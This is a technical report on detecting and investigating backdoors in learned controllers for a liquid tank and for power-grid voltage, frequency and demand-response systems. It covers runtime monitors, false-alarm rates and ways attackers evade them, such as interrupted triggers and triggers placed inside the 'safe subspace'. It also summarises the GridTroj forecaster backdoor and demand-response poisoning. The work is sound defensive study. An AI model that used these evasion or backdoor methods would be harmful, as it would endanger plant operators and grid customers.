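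Even well-designed searches cannot prove that such a policy is clean, no matter how many of them fail. The operator would have to rely on independent retraining instead.

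## Watching the policy in operation

A monitor that runs beside the policy doesn't have to search for the trigger, because an attacker has to present it to use the backdoor. The monitor only has to detect when the readings, the network's internal signals or the commands differ from those of clean operation. It may therefore catch triggers that no search could find, such as a long sequence fed to a policy with memory, but only after the trigger has appeared.

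The monitor has to decide within one control period, which is ten seconds for the tank and between 10 milliseconds and a second for the radio-network controllers in *ORAN-DEFEND*. It must also raise few false alarms, and the operator has to decide in advance what happens after an alarm.

### Counting false alarms

A detector that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of normal steps sounds accurate. On a loop that acts once a second, it raises

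86,400 × 0.001 ≈ 86 false alarms a day,

or one every 17 minutes. Real triggers will be far rarer, so operators would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

The usual remedy is to require several detections in a row. If false detections are independent, the probability of k in a row is 0.001ᵏ. In a plant they are rarely independent, because a worn sensor or a start-up keeps the readings unusual for a while. The last column is based on an assumed 90 per cent chance that each false detection is followed by another.

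| Detections required in a row | False alarms if independent | False alarms if they cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 a day | 8.6 a day |
| 2 | One every 12 days | 7.8 a day |
| 3 | One every 32 years | 7.0 a day |
| 5 | One every 32 million years | 5.7 a day |

With clustering, it would take 40 detections in a row to limit false alarms to one a week. The engineer can run the detector over a year of trusted plant records to see which column is closer to the truth.

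Waiting also delays the response. On the tank, 40 ten-second steps with the valve shut raise the level by 40 centimetres, which is tolerable when the level starts 1.5 metres below the top. In the *Stop-and-Go* simulations, the backdoored car crashed within a second, which left no time to wait. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) reports that its backdoored agents needed at least 7 malicious steps in a row to fail at Atari games, and 10 in contests between simulated robots. Waiting for five detections would leave two to five steps to recover.

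Detectors also miss some triggered steps. One that catches 75 per cent of them takes about 13 steps on average to produce five detections in a row, and an attacker who interrupts the trigger at every fifth step may never set off an alarm that requires five in a row. Requiring any three detections within five steps works better. This rule catches a continuous trigger within the first five steps 90 per cent of the time, and independent false detections would set off the alarm only about once in five years.

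### Cleaning the readings

Some defences alter the readings before the policy receives them, as the image masking on the robot arms did. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) rely on the tendency of clean readings to vary together. They find the few directions in which clean readings mostly vary, called the safe subspace, and project each new set of readings onto it, which removes any part of the readings outside it.

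In steady operation, for example, the tank's outflow stays close to its inflow, so the clean readings lie near the line where the two are equal. If an attacker adds 0.004 cubic metres a second to an inflow reading of 0.010 while the outflow is also 0.010, projection moves both readings to 0.012. Half of the false increase remains in the inflow reading, and the outflow reading is now wrong too. A real surge in the inflow would produce the same two readings before projection, and projection would remove half of the increase from the inflow reading when the policy needs to open the valve.

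Bharti and colleagues prove that a policy protected this way comes within ε of the best possible return even when triggers are present. The number of clean interactions this takes is of the order of

D / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

where D is the number of readings and γ the discount factor. With four readings, γ at 0.99 and ε at 1, that is 400 million, or 127 years of the tank's records, before any constant factor. The guarantee covers the worst case, and *ORAN-DEFEND* needed as few as eight clean samples in its tests. A more serious limit is that the proof assumes the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace. An attacker who knows about the defence can break that assumption.

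In the Atari game Breakout, Vyas and colleagues used a tile missing from the wall as the trigger. The gap looks ordinary but can't occur in that position under the rules. Projection removed the trigger that Bharti and colleagues had used, a white square in the corner of the screen, but it left the missing tile in place and the agent played no better.

*ORAN-DEFEND* measured how much of the trigger has to lie outside the subspace for projection to work. It used recorded data from a mobile network, with 160 numbers per state and a controller that chose between maintaining and degrading the service. When the triggers lay entirely outside the subspace, projection restored all of the lost return for all four attacks. The next table shows results for triggers that altered the signals more naturally. It also includes an autoencoder, a network that learns from clean data to compress its input and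 rebuild it.

| Attack | Share of trigger outside the subspace | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

The method also raises an alarm when projection removes an unusually large part of the readings. That alarm was nearly perfect for the triggers outside the subspace but little better than chance for the last three rows. The clean data also need protection, because when a tenth of the samples used to find the subspace contained triggers, recovery for BadRL in the harder test fell from 99.9 per cent to zero. The autoencoder is more promising, but *ORAN-DEFEND* didn't test it against triggers designed to survive it.

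Projection can also hurt normal performance. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) applied it to three Atari games without a trigger, and scores fell by 46 to 61 per cent. This conflicts with the good results Bharti and colleagues reported on two Atari games, and the reason isn't clear. Nobody appears to have tested projection on continuous control, where discarding a small but real difference between two flows could matter more than in a game.

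### Watching the network's internal signals

A trigger made of ordinary values may still produce unusual activity inside the network. Vyas and colleagues tested this on a lava grid with a cross-shaped trigger. They recorded the output of 64 units over 10,000 episodes without the trigger and set each unit's normal range from its 2nd to its 98th percentile. Their detector flags an episode when too many outputs fall outside their ranges.

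The detector caught 92 per cent of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of those without. These figures probably overstate its performance, because the team tried nine versions with 80 thresholds each and reported the best result. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can measure false alarms but can't tell which version would catch the trigger.

A plant also runs continuously rather than in episodes. If the operator treated every ten minutes as an episode and the 3 per cent rate held, the tank would have about 30 false alarms a week. Hour-long episodes would cut that to about five, but the tank can overflow in 25 minutes.

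Each unit's range is set so that the unit falls outside it 4 per cent of the time, so two or three of the 64 units will typically be outside at any normal moment. InfrectroRL, the attack that edits a finished policy's weights, uses one switch unit in each layer, so a detector that only counts unusual units could miss it. A separate alarm for any unit far above its recorded maximum would probably help, though Vyas and colleagues didn't test one. They tested the detector only on the grid game, which has a short list of moves, and only against an attacker who didn't know about it. The detector also requires access to the network's internal signals, which a supplier may not give.

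### Watching the commands for drift

*BehaviorGuard* looks only at the policy's output, so the kind of trigger matters less. For a policy that gives each possible action a probability pₖ, it computes a drift score at every step:

½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²,

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. Suppose the tank policy chooses between closing the valve a little, holding it and opening it. In clean runs, the average probabilities are 10, 80 and 10 per cent, with standard deviations of 5, 8 and 5 points. The average score is then 1.5. If a trigger pushes the probabilities to 98, 1 and 1 per cent, the score jumps to 205.

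The score would also be 205 if the tank were almost empty and the policy were right to close the valve. The averages don't depend on the state, so a correct response to a rare event looks like an attack.

Yu and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, so the detector flags 5 per cent of normal steps. In a control loop that runs once a second, that is 4,320 false detections a day. The system intervenes only after five detections in a row, which would happen by chance every five or six weeks if false detections were independent. From then on, it replaces the policy's action half the time with the action that clean runs most often took at the same step number. This may be reasonable in a game that always starts the same way, but on a tank, that action could open the valve when the level is already low. An operator would do better to switch to a hand-written controller.

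On four Atari games, the defence restored scores with the trigger present to about the clean level. In Breakout, the average rose from 33.1 to 517.8, compared with 445.3 for the unprotected policy without the trigger. Scores without the trigger didn't fall. The recovery is surprisingly complete for a method that lets half of the flagged actions through. Yu and colleagues attribute scores above the clean level to a regularising effect, which they don't test separately.

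They also report good results in the robot contests from *BACKDOORL*, where actions are continuous. But they list continuous-action policies as future work, and the published score needs a list of actions with probabilities, so it is unclear how the method would handle a valve position between 0 and 100 per cent. They also leave for future work attackers who train a policy to keep its drift small.

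### Scoring each step against clean runs

*PolicyGuard* needs neither the policy's weights nor its action probabilities, only the readings and the commands. Guo and Huang first run the policy in a clean environment for 20,000 episodes. They then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. The uncertainty is low near recorded behaviour and rises with distance from it. In the simplest case, with one recorded example and no noise, it is

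1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²),

where d is the distance from the example and ℓ sets how quickly confidence fades. This gives 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. *PolicyGuard* measures distance between encodings of the whole run so far, so it can respond to an odd sequence as well as an odd moment.

The encoding requires a complete run, but an operator can't wait for the run to end. The method therefore attaches the endings of recorded clean runs to the run so far, calculates the uncertainty of the current step for each ending, and averages the middle half of the results. In the tests, 64 endings were about enough.

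*PolicyGuard* had an average AUC of 0.856 on three Atari games and 0.859 on four robot contests with continuous actions, all in simulation. In harder versions of the attacks, a separate losing policy took over whenever the trigger appeared, with no learned link between the trigger and that policy. Several earlier defences fell to chance level on these versions, while *PolicyGuard* reached AUCs of 0.868 and 0.878.

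The false-alarm rate is still far too high for a plant. Against Q-Incept, the detector caught 75 to 80 per cent of triggered steps but wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of normal ones. On a control loop that runs once a second, that would mean about 8,640 false detections a day. Requiring five detections in a row before raising an alarm would still leave nearly one false alarm a day, even if the false detections were independent.

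Guo and Huang tested attackers who knew about the detector. In two of the robot contests, the attacker chose target actions close enough to normal ones to get a normal uncertainty score. The backdoor took hold only when the poisoning rate exceeded 40 per cent, and by then normal performance had dropped and the uncertainty had risen. On Breakout, the attacker tuned the trigger image to evade the detector, but a refitted detector still reached an AUC of 0.837. This is better evidence than there is for the other detectors, but it covers only two strategies. On a slow plant, an attacker might succeed with target actions that differ only slightly from normal ones, if they last long enough.

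### Responding to an alarm

Guo and Huang suggest a safe default action after an alarm but don't build one. If an offline search has already found the trigger, Chen and colleagues' method can also plan around it during operation without retraining the policy. Otherwise, the operator can hold the last good command, switch to another controller, or only record the event.

**Holding** an earlier command is the simplest response. If the monitor waits for several detections, the latest command may already be the attacker's, so the system has to return to the one from before the first detection. A held command also doesn't adjust to later changes. If the tank's inflow then rises by 0.002 cubic metres a second and the outflow stays the same, the level climbs 1.2 centimetres a minute, or 1.5 metres in about two hours.

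**Handing over** to the conventional PI controller or an operator keeps the plant under control, but each false alarm temporarily loses the benefit of the learned policy. If each of 86 false alarms a day led to a separate ten minutes on the fallback, the policy would be off for about 14 hours a day. An attacker who can set off the alarm at will could keep the policy off. The fallback also needs readings that the attacker hasn't falsified, since a PI controller will respond to a false level reading just as a clean policy would. The PI controller's accumulated error must match the current valve position at the switch, or the valve will jump.

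**Recording** neither disturbs the plant nor prevents harm. It also takes staff time. At five minutes each, 86 alarms a day would take about seven hours. Recording makes sense in the first months, when the operator is still measuring the false-alarm rate. The record should include the readings, the commands and, where possible, the network's internal signals from before and after the alarm.

An operator can combine these responses, for example by recording every detection and handing over control after three detections in five steps. On the tank, someone has time to check the level before the switch, but on a loop where harm takes only seconds, the switch has to be automatic. False alarms must then be rare enough for the plant to tolerate all of the switches they cause.

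## Telling a planted backdoor from a natural failure

An operator who has switched to the fallback controller after an alarm still has to find out why the policy misbehaved. Suppose one January night the tank policy shuts its outlet valve while cold liquid is flowing in fast, and an independent high-level switch stops the inflow before the tank overflows. The sensors were reading correctly, and the policy shuts the valve again when an engineer replays the readings. The fault therefore lies in the policy, but the replay doesn't show that someone planted it.

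Clean policies also fail in states they seldom saw, because training maximises average reward. If a state makes up a share p of the steps and a wrong command there reduces reward by c, the average falls by only p × c. If the January state came up once in 100,000 steps and the wrong command loses 100 times the normal reward for a step, the average falls by 0.1 per cent. The average rewards of policies trained from different random seeds often differ by more than that, so training does little to correct the command.

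### Triggers that nobody planted

Some inputs can also act like triggers in clean policies. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports that small calculated changes to the input misled clean policies on four Atari games, whichever of three learning algorithms had trained them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, made clean policies fail without falsifying any input. They took published policies for contests between simulated robots and trained an opponent against each one. In a game where a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker, an ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games. The trained opponent won 86 per cent, lying on the ground in contorted positions while the runner fell over.

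When the team replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed value, the runner won 99 per cent of games against the same opponent, so the failure came from what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games, so odd behaviour alone didn't cause it. The opponent needed 20 million training steps, less than 3 per cent of the runner's total. The opponent's effect was about as large as that of the trigger Wang and colleagues planted in their two-legged racers.

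These results qualify Chen and colleagues' finding that their trigger search turned up nothing in clean policies. One of their contests differs from the runner's game only in how a player wins, but each search stopped after 1,000 episodes, so finding nothing doesn't show that the clean policies had no natural triggers.

Systems trained by different people share some natural weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that beats KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, by capturing a large ring-shaped group of stones. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat a range of superhuman Go programs by hand. KataGo's developer later trained the program on games of this kind. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), new versions of the attack still won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo and 56 per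 cent against the May 2024 version.

The largest count of natural triggers comes from classifiers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 triggers in 56 cleanly trained models, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture made the model misclassify 93.8 per cent of 50,000 test images as the same class. Some of the 315 triggers are unsurprising, such as replacing half of a picture with half of another. Most triggers built on three models also worked more than 70 per cent of the time on other models trained on the same data, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural triggers come mainly from the data.

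*Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which studies models that analyse software, likewise traces natural triggers to chance correlations in honest training data. The tank's records could easily contain such a correlation. Suppose operators shut the outlet valve every winter while they flush the downstream pipe. Nearly all the records with cold liquid then show a shut valve, and a policy that imitates the operators may learn to shut the valve when the liquid is cold. Clean-label poisoning through the temperature sensor would produce the same pattern.

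Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in a training set, leaving the labels correct, and the resulting classifier tended to label any picture with a hat as a cat. A tennis ball also acted as a trigger, though nobody had tampered with the data. A plant engineer is better placed than an image researcher to make assumptions about the data, because a tank's records have to obey a mass balance and no comparable law governs photographs.

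Nobody appears to have counted natural triggers in process controllers. A policy with four inputs probably has fewer than one with hundreds. In Gleave and colleagues' sumo experiments, opponents did much worse in matches between four-legged robots, where they controlled 15 of the victim's inputs, than in matches between humanoids, where they controlled 24. Four-legged robots are also harder to topple, which may explain some of the difference.

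### Training again with other seeds

The engineer can retrain the policy several times with new random seeds and test each version in the January state. Burbano and colleagues made a similar comparison when they applied the same disturbances to clean controllers, none of which crashed. The result depends on the simulator, reward code and data used in retraining, so the engineer should retrain once with the originals and again with independent versions.

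| With the original inputs | With independent inputs | Probable source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure returns | Failure returns | The task, the learning method, or a component common to both |
| Failure returns | No failure | The original simulator, reward code or data, through either a bug or tampering |
| No failure | No failure | Chance in one run, a seed that somebody chose, or tampering with the training machine or the weights |
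| No failure | Failure returns | A fault in the independent inputs |

A simulator bug can cause the same failure in policies trained from every seed. If the code drains the tank whenever the temperature is below 5 degrees, whatever the valve does, every policy trained on it can learn that shutting the valve in the cold is harmless. A planted change to the code would have the same effect. The code's history may help distinguish the two, for instance if the faulty line dates from years before anyone planned to train a policy, but an attacker can write a backdoor that looks like a careless mistake.

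Finding no failure in clean runs can mislead too, because some natural failures appear with only some training seeds. In Gleave and colleagues' sumo contests between humanoids, one victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle a kneeling opponent. Against victims trained from two other seeds, the opponents won only 62 and 45 per cent of games. If a natural failure appears in 45 per cent of clean runs, the chance that ten runs all miss it is about 1 in 400. If it appears in 5 per cent, the chance is 60 per cent. Ten clean runs without the failure therefore make a common weakness very unlikely, but they don't rule out a rare one.

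### What the policy does, and who gains

A planted backdoor often produces the same target action whatever the other conditions are. The engineer can keep the liquid cold and the inflow high, vary the other readings, and see whether the valve shuts every time. Ashcraft and colleagues report that, with the trigger present, clean agents showed the attacker's chosen behaviour in 2 to 5 per cent of episodes in Colorful Memory and 3 to 4 per cent in Modified Safety Gymnasium, where backdoored agents nearly always showed it. In Randomized LavaWorld the rate for clean agents was 23 to 25 per cent, though some of that may come from how the team scored episodes in which the agent never saw the trigger.

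Natural failures can be as uniform as planted ones. The patch that Tao and colleagues found made the model put nearly every image in one class. A valve command also has end stops, so a network that extrapolates badly may output −40 per cent in one cold state and −5 per cent in another, and the valve shuts in both. Varied failures don't rule out a planted backdoor either, because Gong and colleagues' attack taught the policy a different bad action for each state.

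An investigator will also ask whether the failure benefits somebody. A benefit is weak evidence of planting, because almost any failure harms the operator and so helps a rival, an extortionist or somebody with a grudge, and a motive is easy to construct afterwards. The evidence is stronger if the failure matches a list, written before the incident, of who could produce which states and what they would gain. Even proof that somebody caused the January state on purpose doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. The upstream operator might have noticed that the policy mishandles cold liquid and exploited it, as the Go researchers exploited a weakness that nobody had planted.

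### How narrow the region is

The engineer can move each reading away from its January value until the command returns to normal. If the valve shuts only between 3.9 and 4.1 degrees, bad extrapolation is an unlikely cause, because a small network trained on ordinary data usually changes its command gradually. If the valve shuts everywhere below 4 degrees, the cause could be either a backdoor or bad extrapolation.

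Evidence from image models conflicts on whether planted triggers are smaller than natural ones. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) reports that triggers reconstructed from backdoored models used far fewer pixels than those from clean models. Tao and colleagues found the reverse in their example, where the natural patch covered 0.9 per cent of the image and a planted one in another model covered 4.6 per cent. The two studies used different models and search methods, and an attacker can make a planted trigger any size.

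In theory, a planted trigger can be far smaller than any natural one. According to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, natural adversarial examples for a model with d inputs need a change of about √d, while the planted backdoor needs only about d^ε for some small ε. With 10,000 inputs and ε at 0.1, those changes are about 100 and 2.5. With the tank's four inputs, they are about 2 and 1.1, which is too close to tell a backdoor from a natural failure.

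A planted failure region stays wide, like a natural one, if the attacker doesn't train on near misses. Training on known failures may also narrow a natural region, as *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests it did for KataGo. The engineer should therefore check whether anyone has already tried to fix a fault there before treating a narrow region as strong evidence of a backdoor.

### What the training data contained

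If the training data contain no cold liquid with a high inflow, a natural failure is the obvious explanation, but an attacker can exploit this. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) suggests that a good attack places its poisoned data where clean data are improbable. In a plant, those are the states it rarely visits, where natural failures are also most likely. A gap in the data can also be deliberate, since someone can delete every record of a state so that the policy is never trained on it. Attacks that edit the finished weights leave the training data unchanged.

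Records that cover the state but contradict the tank's mass balance are stronger evidence of a planted backdoor. A stuck level transmitter would produce the same contradiction, so the engineer has to check the maintenance log and see whether the errors occur only in records relevant to the failure. A transmitter that sticks at random would also corrupt records of ordinary states.

Khaddaj and colleagues offer a way to measure how much a group of records matters. They define the strength of a feature as

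s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

where g(k) is the model's average result on examples with the feature after training on exactly k of them. For the tank, g(k) could be how far the valve closes in the January state after training with k of the suspect records. If three records are enough to shut it, those records caused the failure. Their detection method assumes that a backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, but they also note that a few pictures of a rare dog breed quickly teach a model that breed. Strong influence from a few records is normal wherever data are sparse.

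### Files that differ from their records

A natural failure doesn't alter files, so a running policy whose hash differs from the one in its signed record is stronger evidence of tampering than anything in the policy's behaviour. The same is true of a simulator or dataset that doesn't match its record. The usual innocent cause of a mismatch is an urgent fix that an engineer didn't log. The operator can estimate how often that happens by checking policies that haven't failed against their records.

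Files that match their signatures don't rule anyone out as a suspect, because a signature doesn't show that a file's contents are safe. Training logs are weak evidence on their own, even if they show a jump in sharpness.

### Putting the evidence together

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, keeps an investigator from reading too much into any one finding. In terms of odds it is

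odds of planting after = odds before × P(evidence | planted) / P(evidence | natural failure).

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before investigating the January failure, the operator thinks that 1 in 1,000 such failures comes from a planted backdoor, or odds of 1 to 999. The engineer then finds that the valve shuts in almost every cold state with a high inflow, and that ten clean retrainings don't reproduce the failure. Suppose those findings together are 50 times more likely if somebody planted the behaviour. The odds of a backdoor become 50 to 999, which is a probability of 50 / 1,049, or about 4.8 per cent, so a natural failure is still about 20 times more probable.

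Next, the engineer finds that the running weights don't match their signed record. Suppose this happens in 60 per cent of planted cases and 3 per cent of natural failures. The mismatch then multiplies the odds of a planted backdoor by 20, raising the probability from 4.8 to about 50 per cent. At a plant that keeps careless records, a mismatch might turn up in 30 per cent of natural failures, so it would only double the odds and raise the probability to 9.1 per cent. If the records are good and the weights match, the probability falls from 4.8 to about 2 per cent.

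| Chance of planting beforehand | After the behavioural evidence | Then a mismatch, good records | Then a mismatch, careless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 91% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

The probability assigned to a backdoor before examining the failure matters as much as the evidence, but nobody has data to estimate it. There is no public report of a backdoored learned controller in an operating plant. A starting probability of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for a policy trained in-house and too low for one downloaded free from an unknown publisher.

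Multiplying the ratios for findings that usually occur together inflates the result. If a narrow region and a failure to recur in other seeds each have a ratio of 7, their product is 49. But if natural failures with one of these features nearly always have the other, their combined ratio is little more than 7, and the probability of a planted backdoor is about 0.7 per cent instead of 4.7.

The other mistake is to compare planted backdoors with clean policies in general, rather than with natural failures that have already happened. Backdoored agents in Colorful Memory showed the chosen behaviour 100 per cent of the time and some clean agents showed it 2 per cent of the time, a ratio of 50. But the tank's engineer is examining the January state because the policy failed there, and a natural failure would also repeat in that state, so the ratio for the engineer's case may be close to 1.

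### What to preserve

The first hours after a failure matter most, because ordinary repairs destroy evidence. For example, overwriting the failed policy with last quarter's erases the only copy of what was running.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | How a plant loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and software on the controller itself | Whether the approved policy was running | Rollback or reinstallation |
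| Readings as the policy received them, its commands, its internal memory | Whether the input or the policy was at fault | Restarts, short buffers |
| Simulator, digital twin, data, reward code, packages and seed | What a retraining has to repeat | The twin's next refit, package updates |
| Disk, memory and logs of the training machine | Tampering during training | The next training job, a shutdown |
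| Access logs, maintenance logs, the upstream unit's records | Who could have changed a file or caused the state | Routine deletion |
| The sensors and the valve | Whether the readings were true | A technician recalibrates or replaces them |

The operator should first copy anything a restart would erase, then stop scheduled refits, retraining and log deletion. Two people should make each copy, record its hash and note everyone who handles it afterwards. Nobody who could write to the policy's inputs should hold the only copy. If a supplier trained the policy, the operator should ask the supplier for the training records at once, since it may also delete old files on a schedule. Experiments should then run only on copies.

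An early test is to replay the recorded readings through the preserved policy. If a policy without memory gives a different command from the one in the log, either the preserved file isn't the one that was running or the logged readings aren't the ones the policy received. Investigators need to explain that discrepancy before anyone retrains the policy.

### When the cause stays undecided

Many inquiries will probably not establish whether the cause was a bug, a chance correlation or an attacker, but the operator can make the tank safe anyway. The operator keeps the tank on its PI controller when the liquid is cold and the inflow is high, retrains without the suspect records or simulator, and tests the new policy in those states.

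Correcting one state isn't enough in either case. Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the opponent that beat it, and that opponent's win rate dropped from 87 to about 10 per cent. But a new opponent trained against the repaired runner won at least as often as the first one originally had. The runner retrained against both adversarial and ordinary opponents also got worse at the normal game, with ordinary blockers winning 57 per cent of the time instead of 48. A repaired tank policy therefore needs the whole acceptance test again, including a fresh search for harmful sequences.

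The cause matters more for the operator's other plants. A planted backdoor puts every policy that used the same supplier, library or dataset under suspicion, along with the accounts that had access to them. The operator can decide which precautions to take without knowing for certain whether the backdoor was planted. If p is the probability that it was, L the loss it would cause elsewhere and C the cost of a precaution, the precaution is worth taking when p × L > C. Suppose taking four related policies offline for a month costs 50,000 pounds and would prevent a 2-million-pound accident if the backdoor is real. The threshold is then 2.5 per cent, so the precaution is worth taking at a probability of 4.8 per cent, even though the failure was probably natural.

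The incident report should list the cause as undecided and give the estimated probability that the failure was planted, along with the evidence that would change that estimate. The operator should keep the files so that investigators can compare training histories if another policy from the same supplier later shuts a valve in cold liquid. A bug in the supplier's simulator would explain both failures as well as an attacker would, so investigators would have to examine the simulator's code before accusing anyone.

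## Assessing learned voltage, frequency and demand-response controllers

The checks described for the tank also apply to learned controllers on a power grid. The main difference is that many grid devices act on the same voltage and frequency, so a backdoor that does little harm in one device can do much more if hundreds run the same policy.

### What the controllers measure and set

On an alternating-current grid, some power flows back and forth without doing useful work. Supplying this reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers it. A volt-var controller uses this effect to keep the voltage steady along a feeder, the local line that carries power from a substation to customers. Engineers express voltages in per unit, a fraction of the normal value, and usually try to keep them between 0.95 and 1.05.

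Frequency depends on the balance of active power, the power that does useful work. It falls when customers draw more than generators supply and rises when they draw less. Generators automatically correct part of any imbalance within seconds, and a slower secondary controller then brings the frequency back to 50 or 60 hertz. Demand response programs pay customers to use less electricity at busy times.

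| Controller | Measures | Sets | Trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt-var | Voltages, loads and solar output along the feeder | Reactive power of solar inverters, steps of capacitor banks, transformer taps | A power-flow simulator, which calculates voltages from loads and generation |
| Secondary frequency | Frequency, and often power flows to neighbouring areas | Output of generators, batteries or inverters | Simulated generators and inverters |
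| Demand response | Customers' meter readings and replies | The price offered for each kilowatt-hour saved | Records of past prices and reductions |

An inverter is the electronic unit that connects solar panels or a battery to the grid. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) in California trains policies that change inverter settings. LBNL says its training software links a public reinforcement-learning library to inverter models and to OpenDSS, a power-flow program. In LBNL's *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation* (2021), the inverters smooth their voltage readings, calculate a response, and then smooth that response. Like the tank's filter, this smoothing would weaken sudden spikes but not slow changes.

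The US Department of Energy describes a controller that adjusts healthy inverters to counteract ones that an attacker has taken over. A reviewer of such a controller should expect that an attacker can create unusual voltages on its feeder, which makes rare voltage patterns more plausible as triggers.

*Fusion of Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Microgrid Control* (2022) reviews learned controllers for microgrids, small networks that can run disconnected from the main grid. In two of the secondary frequency controllers it lists, the learned part adds a correction to another controller's signal. An engineer can cap this correction, which limits the harm a backdoor in the learned part could do.

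### GridTroj: a backdoor in the forecasts

Operators plan much of a feeder's next day from forecasts of local solar and wind output. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes GridTroj, an attack that puts a backdoor in the forecaster and leaves the program that calculates the plan untouched. When the trigger appears in the forecaster's recent input data, the forecaster predicts a pattern that the attacker chose because it leads to a bad plan.

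In what Chen, Xie and colleagues call a black-box attack, the attacker can alter training data and see the inputs and outputs of both the forecaster and the planning program, but doesn't know the forecaster's design, weights or training settings. The attacker must also get the trigger into the live data, for example through a compromised solar installation. However, the researchers' procedure trains a forecaster together with the trigger, so their tests better represent an attack by a vendor who supplies a finished forecaster than one by an outsider who can only add false records. They assume that a separate vendor manages each data stream or forecasting model.

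The attack was tested in simulations of four standard feeders with 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses, which are the points where lines, customers or equipment connect. The forecaster predicted the next day in 15-minute steps, the planning program chose the settings, and those settings were then applied to the true solar and wind output. For volt-var control, the program minimised power losses plus a penalty for voltages outside 0.95 to 1.05. The table compares a clean forecaster with a backdoored one whose trigger is active, averaged over 200 scenarios. The published cost ratios are interpreted here as fractions.

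| Feeder | Voltages outside the band, clean | Voltages outside the band, backdoored | Cost above the best possible plan, clean | Cost above the best possible plan, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 buses | 0.09% | 0.99% | 14% | 103% |
| 33 buses | 0.28% | 1.14% | 17% | 123% |
| 69 buses | 0.06% | 0.73% | 8% | 78% |
| 123 buses | 0.06% | 0.32% | 6% | 45% |

The relative increase in violations is large, but the share of voltages outside the band stays near or below 1 per cent. If the share counts every bus at every step, the 33-bus feeder has 3,168 voltages a day, of which about 36 are outside the band with the backdoor and 9 without it. The paper doesn't report how far outside they were, so it's unclear whether they could damage equipment. The team also tested planning energy purchases and a combined task that included electric-car charging. With the backdoor, an average of 0.28 per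 cent of voltages left the band in the first task and 0.48 per cent in the second, compared with 0.07 and 0.14 per cent with the clean forecaster.

Judging from one run of the combined task on the 33-bus feeder, the attack seems to mainly disrupt schedules. The transformer taps and capacitor banks kept the settings they had without the attack. The false forecast overstated solar power, so the battery didn't charge enough in advance. The operator then had to buy power at peak prices and interrupt car charging in the evening. When the team assumed that the operator couldn't interrupt charging, the planning program found no workable solution.

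Chen, Xie and colleagues also measured how well the backdoor hides. Without the trigger, the backdoored forecaster's mean squared error was 0.050 on the 33-bus feeder, compared with 0.046 for a clean one, and 0.047 compared with 0.041 on the 69-bus feeder. A buyer with several clean forecasters might notice a difference of 9 to 15 per cent, but they don't report how much the error varies between clean forecasters. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data had AUCs of 0.504 and 0.505 on the poisoned data, no better than guessing. Checks against physical limits also found almost nothing, whereas two earlier attacks on forecasters sometimes produced solar power at night.

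These tests don't separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the false input. The clean forecaster appears to have received only clean data, so the tests don't show how badly it would have done with the trigger in its input. The forecasts also weren't compared with those of an independent forecaster, a check that an operator could run without knowing the trigger.

### Poisoned learning in demand response

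Acharya, Dvorkin and Karri (2021), in *Causative Cyberattacks on Online Learning-based Automated Demand Response Systems*, studied an attack on the learning itself. The victim is an aggregator, a company that pools many customers' reductions and sells them to a utility. For each customer it assumes

x = β₁λ + β₀,

where x is the reduction in kilowatts, λ is the price offered per kilowatt-hour, and the two β values describe how the customer responds. After every event, the aggregator corrects its estimate:

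β₁ ← β₁ − η × (predicted x − actual x) × λ,

with a similar update for β₀. Suppose the aggregator predicts 20 kilowatts at a price of 1 dollar, the customer delivers 18, and η is 0.1. Then β₁ falls by 0.2. The aggregator now believes that the customer responds less to money and will tend to offer more next time.

The attacker takes over some customers' equipment and alters their reductions so that the aggregator learns a β₁ that is 5 per cent too low. If β₀ were zero, the aggregator would have to offer about 5.3 per cent more to get the same reduction. The attacker keeps the total reduction at the promised amount, so the utility notices nothing wrong. In the simulation, the attack needed at least 65 events and about 30 per cent of the customers, chosen for their influence on the result.

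This attack is poisoning but not a backdoor, because it has no trigger and the aggregator overpays at every later event. A model with two parameters per customer could hardly contain a backdoor, because a straight line can't be accurate at most prices and badly wrong at one.

The evidence is also limited. Acharya and colleagues created their 50 customers by randomising the records of one New York University building, which had taken part in just over 20 events. The attack needs about three times that many events.

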